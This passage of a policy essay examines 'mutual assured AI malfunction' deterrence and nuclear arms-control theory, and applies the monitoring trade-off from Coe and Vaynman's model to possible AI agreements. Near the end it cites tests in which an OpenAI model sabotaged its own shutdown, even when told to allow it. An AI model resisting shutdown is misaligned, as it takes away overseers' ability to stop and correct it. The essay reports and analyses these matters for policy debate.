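3. They can disrupt a project before it succeeds, because it depends on huge data centres, a fragile supply of chips and laboratories with weak security.
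4. They would rather run the risks of sabotage than the risks of waiting.

A state that bids for sole control should therefore expect sabotage, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the bid.

Besides making this prediction, Hendrycks and his co-authors advise governments on how to make the standoff less dangerous. They say governments should state which projects they would find intolerable and make clear how their responses would escalate, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, then wider hostilities. Governments should also build data centres far from cities, avoid hardening them against attack and work towards inspections. A reader could support inspections while doubting that China would ever attack an American data centre.

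In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney assigns probabilities to the prediction, with the United States as the leader. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to end Communist Party rule or China's standing as a great power. If China does expect this, Delaney estimates a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The product is about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But a six-month delay requires only the first two steps, which have a combined probability of 42 percent. The calculation also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best, where the United States holds back and China never has to attack.

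Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown and an American race that China does nothing to stop. Whether the advice is good depends partly on whether researchers can make superintelligence safe without a long pause. Someone who thinks they can't might accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks they will probably succeed anyway would not.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

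| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| **What a state threatens** | To destroy the attacker's cities | To disrupt the rival's AI project, with wider attacks as a last resort |
| **When it acts** | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **How visible the trigger is** | Usually obvious, despite some false alarms | Gradual progress, mostly inside companies |
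| **How likely the blow is to work** | Almost certain if enough weapons survive | Uncertain |
| **What remains afterwards** | Very little on either side | Two working countries, both able to try again |

The timing matters most. Under MAD a state can afford to wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

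V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of trying. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, an attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 122 when π is 0.9, or 9,100 when π is 0.1. The paper argues that the loser of a race to AGI has no protection like a secure second strike, because the winner would either dominate it completely or lose control of the AGI and ruin both. Fearon would dispute this for a state with nuclear weapons, but a government that believed the paper's argument would not feel safe waiting, and under MAIM it acts earlier, while it still can.

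Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made MAD stable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear trigger and certainty about who attacked, and they are unsure about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAD is the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM is preemption, comparable to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't need a force that can survive an attack. They also argue that the target doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of failure is discouraging whoever causes it.

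They are right about retaliation, but their reply on attribution conflicts with their claim that early, limited sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If China carries out the sabotage and the rival blames Russia or a faulty cooling system, the rival won't recognize it as a warning from China.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

A fairer test is whether MAIM meets the conditions for deterrence of any kind. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gives a checklist:

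1. A state can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Its rival can monitor the line.
3. The rival can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival is believably able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state would gain.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states won't passively let a rival build superintelligence, but thinks their version of deterrence doesn't meet several of these conditions.

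### Seeing what a rival is doing

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's AI progress is hard to monitor. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm, because it needs no new buildings. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed much less hardware than its American counterparts, and senior officials from two administrations said it had surprised them. Spying on a rival's progress could also help a state steal the rival's methods, so the rival has good reason to resist it.

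Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. An intelligence service flags 90 percent of the real bids and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the other 95 projects. On average, it will flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 ordinary projects, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. A service that sounds fairly accurate could therefore lead its government to sabotage mostly ordinary projects.

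Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that they recommend inspections to improve it. But MIRI argues that their plan for getting inspections is circular, because states are supposed to win them by threatening sabotage, yet need them to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening other targets, which a government would resist as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply answers the objection that MAIM creates the visibility problem, but it doesn't show that states could monitor well enough for MAIM to work.

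### Finding a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without people. They distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that laboratories do now, but a laboratory can move from one to the other gradually. If AI did 60 percent of the research one year, 80 percent the next and 95 percent the year after, a rival would find no obvious moment to act. MIRI adds that a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too, whether or not its developers wanted that. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks governments could more easily deter particular military uses of AI than the development of a system nobody can yet describe.

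Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. The example only partly supports their reply, because an unclear threshold is a smaller problem for deterrence than uncertainty about whether anything has happened. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas people outside a laboratory might not notice when its research stopped depending on humans.

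MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already proposed an international moratorium in a 2023 TIME article, with members willing to bomb a rogue data centre. An early line is easier to monitor, but it would also stop much useful AI and require the United States to give up much more than Hendrycks and his co-authors ask.

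### What a delay is worth

Developers who discover sabotage can restore an earlier copy of their model and rebuild a damaged data centre. MIRI notes that even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped AI development, though the sample is small. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

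Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier pointed out that a state loses little more by being attacked than by giving in, since giving in already means losing its AI project. Suppose a state values success at 100, spends 10 on the attempt, and faces sabotage that works 70 percent of the time. The attempt is worth 20 on average, while giving up is worth nothing. To deter the state, a rival would need sabotage that works more than 90 percent of the time, or it would have to threaten other targets too. MIRI fears threats against other targets because they replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment and make a wider war more likely.

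Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop superintelligence. If rivals reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, a developer may choose safer methods, and any resources it uses for protection can't go to research. They also think that in practice no state would keep pursuing superintelligence if it faced the response they describe.

Sabotage works fairly well if the aim is to stop one state from dominating. If the United States is seven months ahead and sabotage delays it by six, its lead falls to one month, provided Chinese laboratories keep working and the United States doesn't sabotage them in return. But the attack only postpones the danger that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, and may even increase it, since the two sides would then be almost level.

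### Escalation

Sabotage may also provoke the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore be too afraid to carry out its threat, and the United States might think it was bluffing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage covertly, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would study the other with near paranoia.

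Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They argue that the race already gives frightened states a reason to attack, and that a known sequence of limited responses gives both sides chances to stop. Their point about the race is fair, since a declining state in Fearon's model attacks even without a doctrine of sabotage. However, their advice would lead governments to prepare attacks and leave their own projects exposed, which makes attacking more tempting. The victim's view of the sabotage also matters more here than whether it is justified, and an American president who had just lost a data centre probably wouldn't accept that it was self-defence.

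Other RAND proposals go in the opposite direction. Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI industry, and Mazarr suggests that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's approach, hardening a project while refusing to negotiate would confirm hostile intentions, so Beijing could see better defences at an American data centre as a provocation even if Washington meant them as a precaution.

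### A state that is already losing

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also noted that a state losing the race may welcome mutual damage. Nuclear war leaves both sides worse off than peace. But suppose the United States can expect 80 percent of the benefits of advanced AI and China 20 percent, and that if each wrecked the other's programme they would start again as equals. China would gain from mutual sabotage, so an American threat to retaliate against Chinese AI wouldn't deter it. Russia has even less to lose. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay that makes the case for MAIM, says Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting the technology first and predicts that he will threaten sabotage too.

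Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They could add that a losing state's eagerness helps deterrence by making its threat more believable. But, as Schelling argued, a threat must also assure the other state that it won't suffer anyway if it complies. If China would gain from sabotaging American AI whatever the United States did, Americans would gain nothing by slowing down. This seems to be the objection that Hendrycks and Khoja answer least fully, and MAIM would need some way to give the losing side a reason to keep the peace, such as a share of the benefits.

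### What governments have done

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have adopted or rejected MAIM. Mazarr judged earlier in the year that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. The White House's July 2025 action plan treated AI as a race, mainly with China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which is close to announcing the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to deter.

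In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. Officials could use the dialogue to explain which projects alarm them, as Hendrycks and his co-authors advise, but the agreement contains no threat of sabotage. An amendment proposed to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Defense Department plan for crises and "strategic opportunities" arising from advanced AI. Such planning would be just as useful to a government that only wanted to protect its own laboratories.

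Some proposals for restraint would be hard to combine with MAIM. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to protect critical infrastructure, including energy, from autonomous attacks. Neither government has endorsed the idea. If they extended the protection to all attacks, it would rule out sabotaging a data centre's power supply.

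Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spies and military hackers routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, so the means of sabotage may exist without any doctrine. But secret preparations can't deter a government that doesn't know about them.

### If algorithms improve faster

MAIM works only if AI advances at a moderate speed. Delaney notes that if progress is too slow, no state gets far enough ahead to be worth attacking, and if it is too fast, rivals have no time to respond. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, while Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months to years. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

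A rival that tried five increasingly severe responses and allowed six weeks for each would need about seven months. That would fit into a recursion lasting a year and a half, but not into one lasting four months. In the shorter case, the rival would have to start with the most severe responses or give up, and so would lose the gradual escalation that is supposed to prevent a war.

Better algorithms also make projects smaller. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat computing power as the main guide to what a project can do. If new methods cut the number of chips needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a project that needs 81,000 chips now would need 3,000 in three years. The smaller project would be much harder to find, and its owners could afford several copies.

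The largest data centres would still matter, because their owners could run the new methods on far more chips. Sabotage might therefore still reduce a leader's advantage even after it could no longer prevent superintelligence altogether. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that states could agree to keep their computing concentrated so it stays visible and vulnerable. Sabotage can't verify that nobody has built a smaller project elsewhere, so the states would need another way to check.

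## What arms control is for

Rivals that fear each other's AI projects could agree on limits instead of preparing to sabotage them. Governments have tried to limit nuclear weapons this way since 1946, and the theory of arms control developed partly in response to the failure of early attempts.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers, including Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Individual countries would do only safer work, such as medical research. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added a rule that no country could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

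Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban and destroy all atomic bombs and then work out the controls. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Neither plan put the steps in an order that was safe for both sides. The American plan required Soviet leaders to open their country to inspectors and give up their own programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after those bombs were destroyed, American scientists would have known how to build more. The Soviet plan required the United States to give up its advantage before anyone could look for a hidden Soviet programme.

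Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) and found that radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support may be weak or cynical. Some Americans backed the plan because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it and take the blame. Stalin may have been determined to get a bomb whatever anyone offered, so the plan's failure doesn't rule out international control. The episode also shows how an offer from the leading state can look like an attempt to make its lead permanent. Chinese officials who suspect a trap in American proposals on AI have a similar worry.

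### Arms control without disarmament

In the 1950s, most people who worked on disarmament thought it either had to wait for better relations between the superpowers or would produce them. Jervis describes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* how a small group of scholars rejected both ideas. In a 1960 essay, Schelling called for looking beyond disarmament to military collaboration between possible enemies.

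Schelling and Halperin developed this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wanted such collaboration to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and less costly to prepare for. Arms control as they defined it, unlike disarmament, does not require governments to reduce or abolish weapons. Two governments might even agree to replace one kind of missile with a larger number of a safer kind.

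Jervis identifies two central claims in the book. The first is that enemies nearly always have some military interests in common, because both can lose a nuclear war. The second is that good arms control doesn't conflict with good military policy, because both aim to prevent such a war. Both claims were risky in a country that remembered Senator McCarthy's hunt for communists. But Gavin (2026) reports in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that many members of the new Kennedy administration had copies of the book within weeks of taking office.

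The Australian scholar Hedley Bull published *The Control of the Arms Race* the same year. He defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy", which also covers more than reductions. Hoffmann (1986), in *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations*, recalls that Bull sharply criticized plans for world disarmament in the book. Bull considered the politics of arms control as well as its technical side, which became important when critics later attacked the theory. His book is less famous than Schelling and Halperin's, partly because his prose is dense (Arms Control Wonk, *Hedley Bull*, 2012).

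### When the aims conflict

A measure that serves one of these aims can work against another. The table gives some examples from the nuclear rivalry.

| Measure | Likelihood of war | Destruction if war comes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend cities against missiles | May rise | Lower if the defence works | Higher |
| Cut both arsenals to a handful of missiles | May rise | Lower | Lower |
| Move missiles from land to submarines | Falls | About the same | Higher |

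Deep cuts can make both surprise attacks and cheating more tempting. If each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 98 percent of them, 20 would survive to retaliate. If each side has only 20, an equally effective attack would probably leave none. Thirty hidden missiles would hardly matter when each side has 1,000, but when each has 20, they would give the cheater 50 missiles to its rival's 20.

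Schelling and Halperin also foresaw the stability-instability paradox, in which making nuclear war less likely can make local wars more common. They thought this tradeoff could be reasonable. In 1976 Brodie argued that arms control should concentrate on saving money, because a war between the superpowers was already very unlikely and nobody could limit the destruction it would cause. Jervis has some sympathy for this view, but adds that arms control may have helped make war so unlikely.

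### Why the theory favours limiting defences

Defending cities against missiles can make a first strike more attractive. Suppose two states, A and B, each have 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 100. If A launches all its warheads, B's defence stops 100 and the other 900 get through. If these destroy nine tenths of B's warheads, B can retaliate with only 100, and A's defence can stop them all. In a crisis, each government would therefore have a reason to strike first, because its defence would stop few of the warheads in a full attack but could stop all of those left for retaliation.

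Each country could also respond to the other's missile defences by building more missiles. President Johnson made this argument in a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967, warning that both countries would spend colossal sums without making their people much safer. In *No Losers*, Perkovich credits the letter with starting the talks that led to limits on missile defence.

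Both arguments support Schelling's preference for protecting weapons over protecting people. But Jervis notes that early writers on arms control rarely said openly that the United States should want Soviet missiles to be safe.

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, objected that the United States could not accept so much stability, because its promise to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons had to be believable. Jervis answers with Schelling's point that the risk of unintended escalation can deter an attack. But he accepts that too much stability could be harmful, because leaders who thought crises were safe would be more willing to start them.

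### The treaty of 1972

The ABM Treaty closely followed the theory. It allowed each superpower two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one, so neither could protect most of its cities. However, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that many of the American officials who accepted the treaty did not accept the theory.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, expected American electronics to produce a much better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 he proposed a system with about a dozen sites, but the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first stage and the vice president broke the tie. Laird decided that Congress wouldn't fund the rest soon, so he began to favour a strict limit on missile defences, which would at least hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. The State Department also wanted a strict limit, but its reason was that it thought missile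 defences were dangerous.

When it later seemed that Congress might pay for more sites, the Pentagon tried to get four for the United States and one for the Soviet Union, but Nixon concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers. Laird's side did win the right to keep testing defences, and a clause that let either country leave if its "supreme interests" were at risk. Laird's side saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. The George W. Bush administration announced in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the treaty.

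The treaty shows that two enemies can agree on an important limit for different reasons, but it is weaker evidence that Schelling and Halperin's reasoning persuaded them. The treaty also saved less money than supporters had hoped. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the administration was using the talks to push Congress into spending much more on arms.

### Gray's case against arms control

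In *House of Cards* (1992), Gray argued that arms control had never worked and never could. In his view, states arm because they disagree about something they might fight over, and the more likely they are to fight, the less willing they will be to give up weapons that matter. He liked to ask, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?", suggesting that agreements follow peace. According to LibraryCat's summary, Gray concluded that agreements must be either impossible or unimportant.

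Gray's followers add that negotiating with an enemy can do harm. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that Gray helped found, argues that officials who expect talks to improve relations will put the talks first, so they will be slow to accuse the other side of cheating and will keep obeying an agreement the other side has broken. David Trachtenberg (2025) applies Gray's argument to the present, saying that Russia and China want to replace the United States as the leading power and won't accept limits on the weapons they need to do so.

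Good evidence supports Gray's starting point. Gavin argues that Schelling and his colleagues relied on a simplified history of surprise attacks and accidental wars. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, followed months of diplomacy that both governments knew would probably lead to war. Jervis, who defends arms control, finds it hard to name even one war that both sides would have called off as soon as it began. He also concedes that changes inside the Soviet Union did more for arms control under Gorbachev than clever proposals did. Still, even if unwanted wars are rare, preventing one might be worth a great deal of effort if it would be nuclear.

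Gray's conclusion is harder to defend. The superpowers banned atmospheric nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow less than three weeks after he ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main port, where Soviet ships unloaded. Gray could reply that these agreements were unimportant, because testing continued underground and Congress was unwilling to pay for a large missile defence anyway. But no evidence could count against his theory if he dismissed every agreement between enemies as unimportant and took every important agreement as proof that the two sides were no longer enemies.

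Another reply, from Perkovich, is that arms control and political relations can improve each other. He agrees that Russia has often cheated, but points out that the United States has withdrawn from agreements that the other side was keeping, including the ABM Treaty. Cheating can also be a sign that the military balance has shifted since the signing, in which case adjusting the terms may work better than abandoning the agreement. This suggests that enemies can agree when both fear the same outcome, even if they want different things, though it doesn't guarantee that a determined aggressor would accept limits.

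### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The two countries signed it in 2010 and agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 warheads each, as counted under the treaty's rules. It stayed in force after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and the two governments extended it in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes how the United States, Russia and China are now all trying to improve their arsenals, partly by deploying more long-range weapons.

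Gray's supporters can fairly say that the treaty failed when relations became bad enough, but they also have to explain why it lasted for years after 2014. Limits seem able to outlast good relations for a while, perhaps long enough to be useful.

### What each aim would mean for AI

Governments that wanted to limit AI would have to decide which danger to reduce. The table applies Schelling and Halperin's aims for arms control to some possible limits.

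| Aim | A limit that could serve it | A possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Make war less likely | No AI for tracking missile submarines or disabling nuclear command systems | Each side loses a way to reduce the damage if war comes |
| Make war less destructive | No AI help with designing pathogens as weapons | Checks could slow down medical research |
| Make preparation cheaper | A cap on computing power | Both sides lose civilian benefits, and a hidden data centre matters more |

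The closest parallel to the ABM Treaty is a limit on using AI to escape retaliation. By the same reasoning, governments should leave each other free to use AI for decoys, secure communications and other protections for a retaliatory force. But ordinary research on sensors could improve both missile defence and submarine detection, so the limit would have to cover how militaries use the research.

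Slower progress at the frontier could also make war less likely, since a gradual shift in power is less dangerous than a sudden one in Powell's model. A cap on the computing power used for training could slow the shift, but it has the same weakness as deep cuts in missiles, because a secret stock matters more when the limit is lower. A secret stock of 50,000 advanced chips adds 5 percent to a cheater's total if each country may have a million, but doubles it if each may have only 50,000.

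Saving money is a weaker reason to limit AI than it was to limit missiles, because missiles earn nothing, while companies build data centres expecting customers to pay for them. The list of aims also leaves out the reason that many supporters of AI limits consider most important, which is that a company could lose control of a powerful AI and cause a disaster in peacetime. Schelling and Halperin worried about accidents because an accident could start a war.

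### What makes a weapon controllable

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares many past attempts at arms control, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. Scharre and Lamberth think success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. A limit is easier to keep if its terms are clear, states can avoid breaking it by accident, other states can check compliance, and few countries have to agree.

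A weapon's military value seems to matter most in whether countries give it up. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but countries have been much more willing to give up gas because it is less useful. Accidents can also end restraint. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. Then in August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

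*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by Lamberth and Scharre, concludes that a ban on all military AI is unworkable but that limits on particular uses might succeed. A rule can also target something visible instead of the AI itself. For example, governments worried about swarms of intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones, because an inspector can't easily tell an intelligent drone from a simple one. The article also suggests controlling chips, since even imperfect controls can stop most people from gathering the thousands needed to train a leading model. Chip controls work less well once someone has stolen or published the trained model, because running it takes much less computing power than training it.

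Matthijs Maas is more hopeful about persuasion in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), which draws lessons from nuclear weapons. Maas argues that organised groups of experts can help create norms and institutions that can slow the spread of even a valuable weapon. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Norms only partly explain this, since American security guarantees also gave allies less reason to build a bomb.

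Maas is less hopeful about accidents. In complex systems whose parts interact quickly, small faults can combine in unforeseen ways, and a human supervisor may not understand what is happening in time. A treaty that only required human control of military AI could therefore leave much of the danger in place, even if Scharre and Lamberth's criteria suggested that states might accept it.

### The dispute of 2026

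*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that governments and companies should agree on restraint before a technology is weaponised or spreads too widely to limit. In April more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles on AI and nuclear and biological weapons. One is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control, and another is that AI must protect human survival.

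Early bans have a mixed record. States banned blinding lasers before any army relied on them, and the ban has held so far. But a 1907 rule against bombing "undefended" cities did little good, partly because its drafters did not foresee how poorly any city could defend itself against air attack. Early bans tend to succeed with weapons that few armies want, and many armies want AI. The principle on human survival is too vague by Scharre and Lamberth's standard of clarity, since governments could disagree endlessly about whether anyone had broken it. The organisers describe the principles only as a starting point and plan a second conference for April 2027.

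Goldstein reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the AI company Anthropic is urging its rivals to pursue AI arms control. He thinks arms control may be necessary but will be hard to achieve.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, build on Gray's work to argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, so no agreement could limit anything important. They expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They also argue that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Verification would fail too, in their view, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, so inspectors would have nothing to count. They recommend denying China advanced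 chips, cloud services and expertise, and developing American AI as fast as possible.

Their point about unequal enforcement is serious, because a treaty that relied on each government to police its own companies would be vulnerable to it. But they also say nobody could inspect or cap computing power, even though their own plan depends on knowing where advanced chips go. They admit that some chips get past the present controls. In Singapore, for instance, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips. If better tracking could fix this, it could also help check a limit on chips, although it would not reveal chips that China made for itself.

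They also do not address dangers from American AI. Denying chips to China would not help if an American company lost control of its model. They cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. They take this as a sign that AI is developing something like a mind of its own, yet still recommend going as fast as possible.

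Perhaps China would join an agreement only if it expected an advantage, but the same was true of Laird and the ABM Treaty. China wants the chips that American export controls deny it, so the United States has something to offer. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that these controls could remain effective for five to ten years. If so, the United States has about that long to trade them for limits on both sides.

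## Why monitoring an agreement can endanger the state that is monitored

A state that promises to limit its weapons can nearly always prove that it is doing so by letting inspectors go wherever they like. Governments rarely allow this, even when an agreement would save both sides a lot of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main reason is that inspectors who can find hidden weapons can also find the state's weaknesses. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

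### Too little monitoring and too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B promises not to arm, and state A watches for cheating and gives B better terms in their disputes. If B arms in secret, each attempt has a chance λ of producing new weapons before A can respond. If it doesn't, A has a chance τ of noticing the attempt. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, B keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

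Here *G* is B's gain from new weapons, relative to what it gets if the agreement collapses, and *k* is the cost of trying to acquire them. *S* is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. It is the most A can offer B for complying, and B loses it if A notices the attempt or if the new weapons appear.

Suppose λ is 0.2, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 5. B then gains 15 on average by arming in secret, and A needs at least a 69 percent chance of noticing to deter B. If the weapons take longer to build and λ is only 0.1, the gain falls to 5 and a 17 percent chance is enough.

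The table adds A's side of the problem, with invented numbers. Keeping the agreement is worth at most 50 to A, so A will break it if inspections make attacking B worth more than 50.

| What A may see | Chance of noticing | Value of attacking, if B's other secrets are elsewhere | Value of attacking, if they are at the same sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 40% | 30 | 30 |
| Weapons factories | 75% | 34 | 52 |
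| Factories and military bases | 90% | 42 | 70 |
| Any place at any time | 99% | 55 | 90 |

When state A needs a 69 percent chance of detecting a violation and state B keeps its other secrets away from the weapons sites, the two can agree to inspections of factories alone or of both factories and bases. Unlimited inspections would tempt A to attack. If the secrets are at the weapons sites, any level of inspection that would deter B from cheating would also tempt A to attack, so no agreement is possible. But if the weapons are slow to build, satellites are enough, and B doesn't have to admit inspectors.

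In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however much B could gain by cheating. A would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing.

Coe and Vaynman's model seems too optimistic for AI because it assumes that a single round of arming achieves little. A government that had closed its own AI project under the agreement would also need time to restart it, and would be further behind than if it had never signed. Coe and Vaynman extend the model in an appendix to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold, but those results would also need to hold for a state whose researchers had moved to other jobs.

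### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he slept. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his bodyguard. Most of the obstruction happened at sites like these.

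American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, much as Acheson had expected only the guilty to fear NATO. They had some reason to, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 war, until the defection of Saddam's son-in-law exposed it.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade. But they explain why a ruler with no such weapons would behave as if he had them.

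Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so rivals could monitor construction through spies and newspapers. But factories that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, since Allied supervisors had checked Germany's forces fairly successfully after 1919. France wanted such inspections for any wider agreement, but Britain refused because its own stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

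In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union escaped the trade-off when negotiating over medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Its negotiators then proposed access to only one missile production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

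Coe and Vaynman report that the rivalries they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The cases are good evidence that governments worry about what inspectors will learn. They are weaker evidence that this worry is the main reason arms control is rare, because governments in a severe rivalry may also not want limits. Gray would have said that Britain and Germany had nothing to agree on in 1933, regardless of inspections.

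### When a weapon looks like everything else

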